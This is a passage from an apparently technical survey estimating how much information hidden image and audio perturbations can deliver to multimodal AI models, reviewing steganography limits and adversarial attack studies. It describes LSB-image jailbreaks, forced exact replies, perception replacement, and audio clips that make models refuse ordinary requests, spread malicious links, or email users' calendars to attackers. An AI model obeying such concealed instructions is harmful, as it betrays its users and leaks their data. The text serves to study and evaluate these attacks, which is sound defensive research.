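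These aims conflict. Vlasov notes that sending nothing avoids detection completely, while filling all the available space will almost certainly get the sender caught. LSB hiding has a large payload, but detection software finds it easily, and it does not survive conversion to JPEG, a common format that shrinks image files by discarding fine detail.

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 coefficients, which describe coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. It then divides each coefficient by a fixed number and rounds the result. The rounding removes the tiny differences that LSB hiding uses to store a message.

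Moskowitz, Chang and Newman showed that a JPEG file can always contain hidden data. They used zero-error capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can deliver messages without errors. JPEG compression rounds an image's coefficients predictably, so a sender can plan around the rounding. Vlasov explains that most JPEG methods change some of the coefficients by 1 after the software has rounded them. A defender may be able to destroy a message by compressing the picture again, but can't assume that a JPEG contains no hidden data.

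### How much stays undetected

Under the square root law, the payload a sender can hide at a given risk of detection grows only with the square root of the carrier's size. For example, a carrier with four times as many elements can hold only twice as many hidden bits at the same risk (*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, 2021).

A simplified calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a detector adds up some measurement over all N pixels, and each of M hidden bits shifts the total by a small amount d. Together they shift it by M·d. The total also differs from one ordinary picture to the next. If the pixels vary independently, each with a spread of s, the total has a spread of s·√N. How well the detector works depends on the ratio of the two:

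M·d / (s·√N)

This ratio stays the same only if M grows in proportion to √N. If the payload grows faster than that, the shift eventually stands out from the natural variation, and if it grows more slowly, the shift eventually becomes too small to distinguish from that variation.

The original theorem concerns a payload spread over many separate carriers, but one can apply it to a single picture by treating its blocks as the carriers. It rests on several assumptions:

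- The sender does not know the statistics of ordinary carriers perfectly, so hiding data always leaves some trace.
- The carriers are uniform. For a single picture, this means that neighbouring blocks are independent of each other, which is rarely true of photographs.
- Both the sender and the detector know how many carriers there are.
- Everything else, such as the camera and the subject, stays the same as the size changes.

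Researchers who test detectors usually also assume that the detector knows which hiding method the sender used.

The law fails without the first assumption, because a sender with perfect knowledge of the statistics of ordinary pictures can make altered ones statistically identical to them. The safe payload then grows in direct proportion to the picture's size. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* derives capacity formulas for this case. According to *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, nobody is likely ever to build such a system for photographs or recordings, because their statistics are not known well enough. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) attributes the conflicting results mainly to disagreement about which methods are realistic.

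The square root law has held up well in experiments on single pictures, even though photographs don't meet all its assumptions. Ker and colleagues tested three hiding methods against four detectors in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) and found a close fit. Vlasov repeated the test on JPEGs with newer methods, using about 9,500 photographs from one camera and 10,000 from seven others. Hidden payloads were harder to detect in larger pictures when the payload size stayed the same, but easier to detect when it grew in proportion to the number of pixels (N). Detection stayed about equally accurate when the payload grew with √N, though a payload proportional to √N·log N fitted slightly better.

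In Vlasov's figures, the detector was wrong 22% of the time when a grey picture of 1,056 by 792 pixels held 36,223 hidden bits, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the square root law, a picture of 2,048 by 1,536 pixels could hold 70,252 bits at about the same risk of detection. That picture has 3,145,728 pixels, as many as the colour values in the earlier example, so the payload is about 2.2% of the nominal space. Even this payload is not safely hidden, given the detector's 22% error rate.

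The amount of data that can be hidden also depends on the pictures. At a similar error rate, pictures from the single camera held about 40 bits for each unit of √N, while those from the seven cameras held about 27. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) warns that the square root law is not usable as it stands because smooth pictures hide data much less well than highly textured ones. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, distinguished the theorem from the rule of thumb and considered the rule of thumb a robust guide.

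A sender with many pictures may do better than the rule suggests. In experiments with up to 16,000 pictures, reported in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025), the safe payload grew roughly as the number of pictures to the power of 0.85. At that rate, a hundred times as many pictures could carry about 50 times the payload, compared with 10 times under the rule. The sender used a detector to find pictures in which hidden data left almost no trace, and put more of the payload in those. The advantage generally shrank when the other side used a different detector.

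The law is a weak constraint on hidden instructions. A payload of 70,252 bits is about 200 times as long as a 20-token instruction, and a shorter message is harder to detect. The law also assumes that someone is running detection software, but most users will at most glance at the picture. An attacker's main difficulty is getting the model to decode the message.

### Can a model read hidden data unaided?

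*Invisible Injections* (Pathade, 2025) tested whether models would follow prompts hidden in images without any help in decoding them. The test hid prompts using the least significant bits of carefully chosen pixels, changes to the kind of coefficients JPEG uses, and a neural network trained to hide messages. The attacks succeeded in 24.3% of trials overall. Among commercial models, the success rate was 14.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16.2% for GPT-4V and 18.3% for Gemini Pro Vision. Rates for four open models ranged from 28.4% to 36.8%. The paper lists an eighth model but gives no result for it.

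The success rate fell as prompts got longer, from 31.2% for prompts of 5 to 10 tokens to 9.4% for those of 26 to 30. Between 39% and 63% of attacks still worked after simulated processing by Instagram, Facebook, Twitter or Google Drive.

Pathade attributes the results to the vision encoder extracting the hidden text by accident, but the study did not measure this and reports no test of whether a model could transcribe a hidden prompt. Software used keywords and similarity of meaning to check each answer for signs of the prompt, and counted the trial as a success if it found them. The published success rates do not separate full obedience from the lowest level of success, a "subtle influence" that only careful analysis would reveal. Harmless control prompts produced false positives in only 2.1% of cases, which suggests that the altered pictures affected the answers somehow.

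Several results make it doubtful that the models were reading the hidden text. Visible text in the picture succeeded only 8.2% of the time, a third as often as the hidden prompts, and it is hard to see why a model would follow data it was never trained to decode more often than words it can read. In the tests by Nagaraja and colleagues, conspicuous text succeeded in at least 73% of trials. The LSB method also kept an 11.2% success rate after three rounds of compression, added noise and resizing, which should scramble the lowest bits.

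The pictures also changed by more than their lowest bits. Their average quality score of 38.4 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 3 steps per colour value, whereas plain LSB hiding changes a value by at most 1. Pathade trained the neural network, the most successful of the three methods at 31.8%, against features of the target models, so it may have worked as an adversarial perturbation without delivering any text. An experiment could test this by hiding a random string and asking the model to repeat it.

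The evidence that people can't see the changes is also weaker than it looks. In a test with 150 participants, people told altered pictures from originals 54.2% of the time. Pathade reports that this does not differ significantly from guessing, but the paper's 95% confidence interval of 51.4% to 57.0% excludes 50%, so people apparently did slightly better than chance. Three standard statistical detectors flagged between 35% and 41% of the altered pictures.

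### Telling the model how to decode

A second study reports much higher success rates, but the attacker did far more to help the model. In *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used LSB hiding for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. They hid a forbidden request in a picture and sent it with a harmless-looking text prompt. On one set of 750 requests, the attack succeeded in 91.2% of cases against GPT-4o, 95.1% against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 65.9% against Qwen2.5-VL-72B. An attack counted as a success if, within five attempts, the model gave an answer that an AI judge scored at the highest level for harmful compliance.

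Here the attacker is the user, and the text prompt tells the model that the picture contains a message and how to decode it, so the instruction is not hidden in the sense used so far. More importantly, the initial version of the prompt included the same bits as text, for the model to use if it could not access the picture. In one published example, a model replied that it had no access to the image file and used the text instead, so none of the message came from the picture.

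Wang and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. In a test without the concealment, they removed the rewritten prompt and the hidden data together, and success against Gemini fell from 95.1% to 4%. The drop shows that the combination matters, but not what the picture contributed. To find out, they would have needed to send the same prompt with an unaltered picture, and an altered picture without the bits in the text.

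The paper also gives one example in which GPT-4o recovered the word "Cat", 24 bits, after the prompt was clarified. The printed prompt does not contain the bits. If the model read them from the picture, that would be unexpected given ordinary image processing. But a model told to find a three-letter word could easily guess "Cat", and a single example can't rule this out.

The study provides better evidence about filters. Nearly 98% of the inputs passed both a text filter and an image filter. Both filters were AI models that looked for unsafe content, not software for detecting hidden data, and the picture showed nothing objectionable. Such a filter can miss a concealed request whether or not the target model can decode it.

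### Storage, undetected payload and obeyed instructions

Pathade's main test used 160 attack prompts. Identifying one of 160 equally likely prompts takes 7.3 bits. At the test's 24.3% success rate, each picture would deliver about 1.8 bits on average if every success revealed which prompt the picture contained and every failure was recognisable as one. The scoring did not require a success to reveal the prompt, so the test may have demonstrated less.

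| What we count | Bits per picture | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal storage | 3,145,728 | One bit per colour value, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels |
| Payload that is hard to detect | About 70,000 | Grey JPEG with as many values; detector wrong about a fifth of the time |
| Choice of instruction the model acts on | At most about 1.8 | Pathade's test, on the assumptions above |

The first figure is more than a million times the last. The last is the least certain, because a test with more prompts could have demonstrated more. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates may not apply to current models.

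The comparison would change completely if an assistant had a tool that decoded the hidden bits for the model. Sinha and Chavan (2026) showed something similar in *Hiding in Plain Floats*, using text hidden in arrays of numbers instead of pictures. After trusted software decoded the text, current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often repeated it in their output.

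## How much control do imperceptible image changes give?

An adversarial perturbation is a set of small pixel changes that an attacker designs around the way the model normally processes a picture. It therefore needs no separate decoder, unlike a steganographic instruction, which has no effect unless something decodes it.

### Budgets and access

Researchers limit a perturbation with a budget. Under a budget of 8/255, no colour value can change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. A budget of 4/255 allows changes of up to 1.6% of the scale, and at 1/255 each value can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same. Another kind of budget limits the combined size of all the changes, so a few values can change more if most hardly change.

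A budget limits how many pictures the attacker can choose from. At 8/255, each colour value can take at most 17 settings, which is about 4.1 bits. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels can therefore carry at most about 12.9 million bits of the attacker's choosing. Like the storage figure for steganography, this number doesn't measure how a model responds to the picture. The budget doesn't measure what people notice either. Researchers often call a perturbation imperceptible because its budget is small, without testing it on anyone.

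Results also depend heavily on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each colour value affects the output. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. They usually compute the perturbation on a different, open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

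### From fixed strings to slanted answers

*Abusing images and sounds for indirect instruction injection in multi-modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced perturbations that carry instructions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the image makes the model write a string that the attacker chose. The chat system then feeds this reply back to the model as part of the conversation, and the model follows the instruction in it. The user can see the instruction in the model's first reply. The 2023 paper gave examples but did not systematically measure how often the attack worked.

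The self-interpreting images of Zhang and colleagues are harder to notice, because the model still answers the user's question. The researchers had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each of 15 pictures and answer them in the desired manner. They then computed perturbations that made three open models answer similarly, and tested the perturbations on held-out questions. They tried twelve aims, including a positive tone, a political slant, another language, an advertisement and a web address. The table shows how often the answers had the intended property in five cases, with a perturbation budget of 32/255.

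| Aim and model | Unaltered picture | Typed instruction | Perturbed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, MiniGPT-4 | 0% | 79% | 80% |
| Spanish, LLaVA | 0% | 1% | 21% |
| Advertisement, MiniGPT-4 | 0% | 36% | 51% |
| Web address, InstructBLIP | 0% | 1% | 31% |
| Negative tone, LLaVA | 3% | 25% | 5% |

In several cases the altered image steered the model better than a typed instruction did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on picture descriptions had suppressed some of the underlying language model's abilities, and that the perturbations restored them. But for some aims the images hardly changed the model's answers, and InstructBLIP's answers were negative less often under attack (18%) than without it (26%).

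The language results allow a rough estimate in bits. Suppose the attacker picks English, Spanish or French with equal probability, so the choice contains 1.58 bits. MiniGPT-4 answered in the chosen language 100%, 80% and 79% of the time, respectively. If every failed attempt came out in English, one answer would carry about 1.04 bits of information about the attacker's choice.

A budget of 32/255 is about an eighth of the scale, a lot for a change people are not supposed to notice. To show that the pictures kept their quality, Zhang and colleagues used a similarity measure on which identical pictures score 1. The perturbed pictures scored about 0.35, close to the 0.38 for ordinary edits such as flips and changes of perspective. This comparison is weak because a flip lowers the score by moving everything in the picture, without adding visible noise. Halving the budget to 16/255 cut the share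 of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 26%, compared with 18% for unaltered pictures.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their perturbations transfer to other models. Perturbations computed on one version of MiniGPT-4 raised the share of positive answers by 17 to 34 percentage points on four other open models, but they failed on GPT-4o, where the share fell from 28% to 23%. The researchers kept the most successful of ten versions of each perturbation, so an attacker who could not try all ten might do worse.

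### An upper bound for robots

*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) proves an upper bound for vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's next movement. Tai cites tests in which perturbations of 16/255 cut the success rate of one such model, OpenVLA-7B, from 95% to under 5% on simulated tasks. The theorem concerns how well a model can withstand such attacks, and making a robot fail requires much less control than making it do something specific.

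Let X be the clean picture, δ the perturbation and X̃ the perturbed picture. Let A be the model's action for the clean picture, Ã its action for the perturbed one, and A\* the action an expert would take. Then

I(A\*; A) + [I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ)] ≤ H(A\*) + I(X; X̃)

Tai calls the first term capability, since it measures how much the model's action reveals about the expert's. The part in brackets, robustness, measures how much the action under attack still shares with the normal action, minus what the normal action shares with the perturbation.

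The proof has three steps. First, the model's action can't contain more information about the expert's action than the expert's action itself contains, so capability is at most H(A\*). Second, I(A; Ã) is at most I(X; X̃), because each action depends only on its own picture and processing can't create information, so the two actions can't share more information than the two pictures do. Finally, I(A; δ) is never negative, so leaving it out can't lower the total.

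Tai measured these quantities in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). H(A\*) is only about 26 nats for OpenVLA, so nearly all of the right-hand side comes from I(X; X̃). Nobody can calculate this term directly for pictures with 49,152 colour values. Tai first treated the perturbation as random Gaussian noise and the colour values as independent, which gives a figure of around 10⁵ nats. In real pictures, however, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A second estimate breaks the pictures down into uncorrelated patterns of light and colour, and adds up

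½ log(1 + λ/σ²)

for every pattern, where λ is how much the pattern varies from picture to picture and σ² is the strength of the noise. This lowers the estimate about thirtyfold.

| Budget | I(X; X̃), independent values | I(X; X̃), patterns | Capability plus robustness, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 186,500 nats | 5,970 nats | 7.8 nats |
| 4/255 | 152,500 nats | 4,932 nats | 7.8 nats |
| 8/255 | 118,600 nats | 3,900 nats | 7.8 nats |
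| 16/255 | 85,100 nats | 2,888 nats | 7.8 nats |

Tai estimates that the two sides differ by three to four orders of magnitude. At 8/255, the table's figures imply a factor of about 500 with the pattern estimate and about 15,000 without it.

The thirtyfold reduction may be due more to the size of the sample than to the statistics of natural pictures. Tai estimated the patterns from 1,500 frames for each group of tasks, which can reveal at most 1,499 patterns, or one for every 33 colour values. In the table, each doubling of the budget lowers the pattern estimate by 1,012 to 1,038 nats. If all 1,499 patterns were far above the noise, each would lose 0.69 nats, for a total of 1,039, which almost exactly matches the table. More frames would therefore probably have revealed more of these patterns and raised the estimate. The theorem doesn't depend on this, but the 3,900-nat figure is an estimate,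 not a proven ceiling.

Tai also derived a tighter bound that replaces the pictures with the encoder's output. At 8/255, this reduces the right-hand side to between 86 and 142 nats, and capability is 5% to 9% of that. The tighter bound applies only to models that share the encoder, and its value depends on the perturbations Tai measured.

### What the bound can certify

The main difficulty in applying the theorem to hidden instructions is that I(X; X̃) measures how much of the clean picture survives the attack. Tai calls this term the channel capacity of the attack, but it is largest when the attacker changes nothing and shrinks as the budget grows, even though a larger budget gives the attacker more messages to choose from. Evaluating hidden instructions requires the mutual information between the attacker's choice of message and the action Ã, and the theorem does not contain that quantity.

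Under the theorem, no redesign of the model can raise the total of capability and robustness above a limit set by the task and the attack, but this limit is so loose that it rules out very little in practice. OpenVLA uses about 8 of the roughly 3,900 nats allowed, so even a far better or far worse model would satisfy the inequality. Tai found no violations in 308 cases, as we should expect of a proven inequality with so much room to spare. The limit is about 5,600 bits, so even if it measured the right thing, an evaluator couldn't use it to show that a picture cannot deliver a 340-bit instruction.

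Counting the possible outputs gives a much lower limit. Each OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers with 256 possible values each, or 56 bits in total. An image can therefore determine at most 56 bits of one action, or 560 bits of ten actions, whatever the budget. Models that write text have far more possible outputs, so this limit restricts an attacker much less.

### Forcing an exact reply

Demonstrations show what attackers have already achieved. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made models give an exact reply chosen in advance, whatever question came with the image. They had full access to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used a budget of 16/255 for the image changes. They counted an attempt as a success only if the reply matched the target character for character.

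Ordinary perturbations often stop working when the question changes. Wang and colleagues traced this to attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. When an attack carried over to a new question, the picture still influenced the reply more than the question did, but this was no longer true when the attack failed. They therefore computed perturbations that produced the target reply and kept the model's attention on the picture. The table gives the average success rates for five target sentences.

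| Model | Original question | Reworded question | Unrelated question | Unrelated question, ordinary perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% | 23.8% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 98.0% | 89.0% | 64.5% | 29.6% |

Smaller budgets also worked. At a budget of 4/255, with one of the target sentences, InternVL-2.5 gave the exact reply to 92% of the original questions and 74% of unrelated ones.

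A choice among five sentences carries at most 2.3 bits, no matter how long the output is or how reliably the model repeats them. In another test, image changes within a budget of 8/255 made InternVL-2.5 write more than 6,000 tokens on average, but the attacker had chosen only that the reply should be long.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing capacity in another experiment, which used targets of 20 to 100 unrelated everyday words, again with InternVL-2.5. For targets of up to 60 words, the success rate stayed above 90% with the original question and remained high with reworded ones. It declined as the targets got longer, especially with unrelated questions, but the attack still sometimes worked at 100 words.

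Random words are a harder test than familiar phrases. Once a model has written the beginning of a stock refusal, it is likely to write the rest anyway, so the perturbation has to contribute very little. In a random sequence, the earlier words are almost no help in predicting the next one, so the perturbation has to supply the information for each word.

The paper prints a single list of 100 different words. If an attacker could make the model write any 60 of them in any order, there would be about 2³⁶⁶ possible sequences, so each picture would carry about 366 bits. That is slightly more than the 340-bit maximum for the 20-token instruction in the earlier example. At a 90% success rate, each picture would deliver about 330 bits on average, provided that failures were recognisable. The experiment doesn't establish this rate, because it seems to have used one list, and other sequences might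 be harder to force. A proper capacity test would draw a new sequence for every picture.

The forced output was also only text. If an assistant's software runs commands found in the model's replies, a forced reply could trigger an action, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. Their perturbations also transferred poorly from InternVL-2.5 to the other three models.

### How small can the budget be?

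In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) looked for the smallest perturbation budget that works when the attacker has the model's weights and nothing alters the image afterwards. Earlier work had mixed results at a budget of 4/255. Zhang and colleagues report that, at that budget, Bailey and colleagues could make LLaVA output a fixed string in 94% of trials but could not get it to assert a false fact consistently.

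Their own attack makes the model treat one picture as another. For example, it changes a photograph of a dog until each vision token resembles the token at the same position in a photograph of a cat. They tested 469 pairs of pictures on Qwen3-VL and counted a replacement as complete only if the model's answers named the new object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original was there.

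With a budget of 4/255, the attack achieved complete replacement in 38.2% of the pictures, and the model confirmed the new object in 80.6%. Complete replacement rose to 72% at 16/255 and fell to 8.7% at 2/255. On video, a budget of 1/255 was enough for complete replacement in 35.9% of 128 clips. Changes of 1/255 are as small as those in least-significant-bit hiding, which ordinary models have no obvious way to decode. The model responds to these changes because the attacker computed them from the model's own encoder.

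The pictures showed objects from 102 categories. A free choice among them carries 6.7 bits if all are equally likely, so a success rate of 38.2% would deliver about 2.5 bits per picture if failures were recognisable. The attack may have delivered more, because the model also picked up details of the target picture. In one case it described the target picture's tabby cat lying on the original photograph's stone steps. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar call such mixtures "semantic fusion".

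These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers did not test whether the perturbations transfer to other models or survive compression. The video attack altered only the frames that the software would pass to the model, so a different sampling rate would select frames without the perturbation. A single AI judge scored all the answers, and nobody compared its scores with human judgement.

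### Commercial models

Companies keep the weights of most commercial models secret, so attackers have to rely on transfer. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that two earlier methods succeeded in more than 90% of captioning tests, even against GPT-4o. But those attacks aimed to make the model describe a different picture, which can convey a general subject but not an exact sentence or command.

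To make a model produce specific text, Ding and colleagues combined a faint overlay of the target words with a perturbation computed on open encoders. The overlay alone had little effect unless the user asked about text in the picture, so they used the perturbation to reinforce it. They tested the combination on two tasks with several closed models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, and report that it outperformed earlier methods by a large margin. But the attack is partly typographic, since the picture contains the target words, and we can't tell from the comparison how much the perturbation would achieve without them.

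Ding and colleagues also disagree with Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar about earlier work. Ding's team reports that Bailey and colleagues, in a 2023 version of their study, failed to force a specific string within a budget of this kind. That is hard to reconcile with the 94% that Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar quote from the 2024 version.

Attackers without access to a model's weights seem to find it much easier to convey the gist of a picture than exact words. Attention Hijacking gave the most precise control but hardly transferred to other models, while the methods that succeeded against GPT-4o gave only loose control.

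### An earlier scaling law

A 2023 study had already related an attacker's input to a model's output in bits, though without using images. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, attacked the activations of text models, which are the vectors a model computes from its tokens. Fort changed the vectors of the first few tokens directly and tried to make the model continue with a random sequence. The longest sequence that succeeded half the time grew in proportion to the number of tokens attacked:

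t_max = κ·a

Here a is the number of attacked tokens, and κ is the number of output tokens each one controls. For Pythia-70M, a small open model, κ was about 24, and for the 1.4-billion-parameter version it was about 120.

Fort then compared the number of bits the attacker sets with the number of bits in the output. Pythia-70M represents each token with 512 numbers, stored in 16 bits each, so the attacker sets 8,192 bits. The 24.2 output tokens come from a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries, so they contain about 378 bits. The attacker therefore needs 21.7 input bits for each output bit. This ratio was between 15 and 25 for five Pythia models (Fort's summary gives about 16 to 25), even though the largest had 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. It was 49 for Microsoft's Phi-1. Replacing input tokens, as an ordinary user could, took about 8 input bits per output bit on Pythia-70M.

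The ratio depends on how we count bits. Fort counted all 16 bits of every number as input, although a trained model probably doesn't use them all. Fort also didn't limit the size of the changes and left size-limited perturbations to later work.

Fort argued that the results matter for models that read images, because those models also insert vectors directly into the language model. If κ had the same value for vision tokens, one token could determine dozens of words. But an attacker who changes pixels can't set the vectors freely, because the encoder limits which vectors a picture can produce and the budget limits them further. None of the image studies described above measured Fort's ratio, so we don't yet know whether the law holds for pixel changes within a budget.

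### Comparing the bounds with the demonstrations

The published figures differ in almost every respect that matters for a comparison.

| Work | Model | Access | What the figure describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tai | OpenVLA (robot control) | Any attacker | Limit on capability plus robustness | About 3,900 nats at 8/255 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MiniGPT-4 | Weights | Language of the answer | About 1 bit per answer at 32/255 |
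| Wang and colleagues | InternVL-2.5 | Weights | Exact reply in random words | Over 90% success up to 60 words at 16/255 |
| Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar | Qwen3-VL | Weights | Object the model perceives | 38.2% success at 4/255 |
| Fort | Pythia (text only) | Direct changes to activations | Input bits per output bit | 15 to 25, with no size limit |

Tai's limit and the 366 bits suggested by the random-word test come from different models with different outputs, and Tai's limit describes what survives of the original picture. Dividing the 366 bits by that limit therefore would not give the share of capacity in use. Counting the possible pictures gives a ceiling on what the attacker can write, which is millions of bits for a large image. The demonstrations suggest a few hundred bits at most. None of these works gives both a useful ceiling and a demonstrated rate for the same model, budget and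 output.

Evaluators of covert channels normally assume the worst case, but with a ceiling of millions of bits, they would have to rate every picture as unacceptable. Relying on demonstrated rates instead would be risky, because those rates depend on how good the attacks are. With a budget of 16/255, an ordinary attack that optimised Qwen3-VL's text output replaced the object completely in about 24% of pictures, hardly more than with a budget of 4/255. The attack on the model's vision tokens succeeded three times as often with the same 16/255 budget, so an evaluator who had tried only the ordinary attack might have thought the model fairly resistant.

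## How much can hidden audio deliver?

Sound takes time to play, so the rate at which audio carries a hidden instruction can be measured in bits per second, the unit that evaluators used for covert channels. Unlike a picture, a recording can hold a longer message the longer it lasts.

A recording with 16,000 values a second, each of 16 bits, can store at most 256,000 bits per second. How much of that can influence a model depends on how the model takes in sound.

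### Transcripts and end-to-end models

In older voice systems, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a separate program acts on the text. These systems are comparatively easy to rate because the attacker's message has to pass through the transcript, and a recogniser may be able to write only a limited number of characters per second of sound.

Current audio models process sound directly. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three designs: models that convert sound into tokens from a fixed list, models that convert it into continuous vectors, and models that do both. A token from a list of 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits, which limits how much information the input of a purely token-based model can carry. Continuous vectors have no comparable limit. In all three designs,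 the length of the reply no longer depends on the length of the recording, so the limit that a transcript imposed no longer applies.

### From disguised commands to 50 characters per second

Researchers have been hiding voice commands for about a decade. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) traces the work back to distorted commands that attackers played aloud to assistants such as Google Now and Siri. In 2017, DolphinAttack moved commands into ultrasound, which people can't hear. A microphone's response is not exactly proportional to the sound that reaches it, and this distortion turns part of the ultrasound back into ordinary speech inside the device.

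Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered existing recordings instead. They targeted Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser, with full access to its weights. For each of 100 recordings, they chose ten false transcripts and made DeepSpeech produce every one exactly. The added sound's peak averaged 31 decibels below the recording's peak, or about 3% of its amplitude.

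DeepSpeech divides each second of sound into 50 frames and writes at most one character per frame. Carlini and Wagner reported reaching this maximum of 50 characters per second, which is several times faster than people speak. This required louder changes, 18 decibels below the recording, or about 13% of its peak. They wrote that the attack was effective at this speed but gave no separate success rate, and they didn't test whether listeners noticed the changes.

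To convert this to bits, we can assume that all 27 symbols DeepSpeech writes (26 letters and the space) are equally likely. Each then carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, so the rate is

50 × log₂ 27 ≈ 238 bits per second

This is slightly too high, because DeepSpeech merges identical characters in neighbouring frames. To write a double letter, it has to leave a blank frame in between, so the second letter takes two frames. Millen's counting method can correct for this. If N(t) is the number of transcripts that take exactly t frames, then

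N(t) = 26·N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

because 26 of the possible next characters take one frame and the repeated one takes two. The growth factor x satisfies x² = 26x + 1, which gives x ≈ 26.04. That is 4.70 bits per frame, or 235 bits per second.

Both figures are more than twice the 100 bits per second that the Orange Book called high. At either rate, the 340-bit instruction from the earlier example would take about a second and a half. But these are upper limits for an old recogniser whose weights the attacker had. Real sentences carry far fewer bits per character than random strings, which Carlini and Wagner did not test. They fed their audio files directly to the recogniser, and the attack failed when they played the sound through a speaker and recorded it again.

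Later researchers worked on these weaknesses. According to *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019), most of Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working if someone added random noise too faint to hear. CommanderSong, a 2018 attack, did work when played through the air, but its developers tested it only on music. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues used louder sounds in a recording to mask their changes, and a study with human listeners supported their claim that the changes were effectively imperceptible. They could still make the system transcribe any full sentence they chose, but they only simulated playing the sound in a room.

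### Hijacking a model with a 15-second clip

In Chen and colleagues' AudioHijack attack, the attacker alters a recording, for example of a meeting. A user then gives it to an assistant with a typed or spoken request, which the attacker can't see or change. As in the 2023 work on image and sound injection, the alteration makes the model write a reply the attacker chose, and the model may then act on it.

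The researchers tested 13 open models for six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to hear nothing, refusing ordinary requests, stating falsehoods, passing on a malicious link, adopting a persona and misusing tools. For each chosen reply, they used 100 user requests to compute changes to a 15-second clip, then tested the altered clip on 100 other requests. Three AI judges decided whether the misbehaviour had occurred, except in the tool tests, where the researchers checked whether the model had made the intended tool call.

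Average success ranged from 79% to 96%. Both extremes come from the tool tests, which covered only three models. The highest figure was for a web search, and the lowest was for a two-step attack in which the model listed the user's calendar entries and emailed them to the attacker. One model often asked for confirmation before sending the email. For the other five kinds of misbehaviour, averages across all 13 models were between 84% and 94%.

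The attack worked much less well on SpeechGPT, which wrote the chosen reply in only 23% to 57% of trials. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its list of 1,000 audio tokens. Two other token-based models have more than 16,300 each, which allows about 14 bits per token, compared with SpeechGPT's 10. But picking one of ten replies takes only 3.3 bits, so SpeechGPT had enough capacity. The short list more likely hinders the attack by giving small changes to the sound fewer ways to alter the tokens.

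**Imperceptibility.** The researchers shaped their changes to sound like a room's echo and judged the result with acoustic measures rather than human listeners. The altered speech scored 3.16 on a standard estimate of speech quality that runs up to about 4.5, while speech with a conventional perturbation scored 2.23. But they compared the altered clips with originals to which they had already added an echo, so the score leaves out the echo itself, which is the most noticeable change. A listener who had never heard the original might not find the echo suspicious, but nobody tested this.

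The attacker needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one. To attack commercial services from Microsoft and Mistral, the researchers computed clips on open models from the same families. On two services that ran close counterparts of those open models, the clips succeeded 52% to 98% of the time, depending on the misbehaviour. On a larger Mistral model that shared only the audio encoder, they succeeded 14% to 65% of the time, with the lowest rate for the malicious link. A new clip would probably succeed less often, because the researchers used only trials that had already succeeded on the open models. They sent the clips as files and reported no tests with clips played aloud.

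As a defence, a prompt that warned the model and gave examples of attacks lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six misbehaviours. Asking the model to check its own reply caught 28% of attacks. A detector that examined how the model divided its attention between the recording and the request caught 93%. When the attacker adapted to this detector, the detector still caught 69%, and the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points.

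With ten possible replies and a success rate of about 90%, each clip in the main test delivers an estimated 3 bits, or about 0.2 bits per second. Under the Orange Book, a channel that slow would have been acceptable in most settings. But the rate is low mainly because the researchers tried only ten replies, so it isn't very meaningful.

The rate also depends on the rest of the recording. Altering 15 seconds of a one-minute clip made the attack on one model succeed 97% of the time, but altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip made it succeed only 58% of the time. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised this to 89%. The same message therefore needs more seconds of altered sound in a longer recording.

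### Through the air

An attacker who can't alter a file may still be able to play a sound near the user's device. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone then distort the signal.

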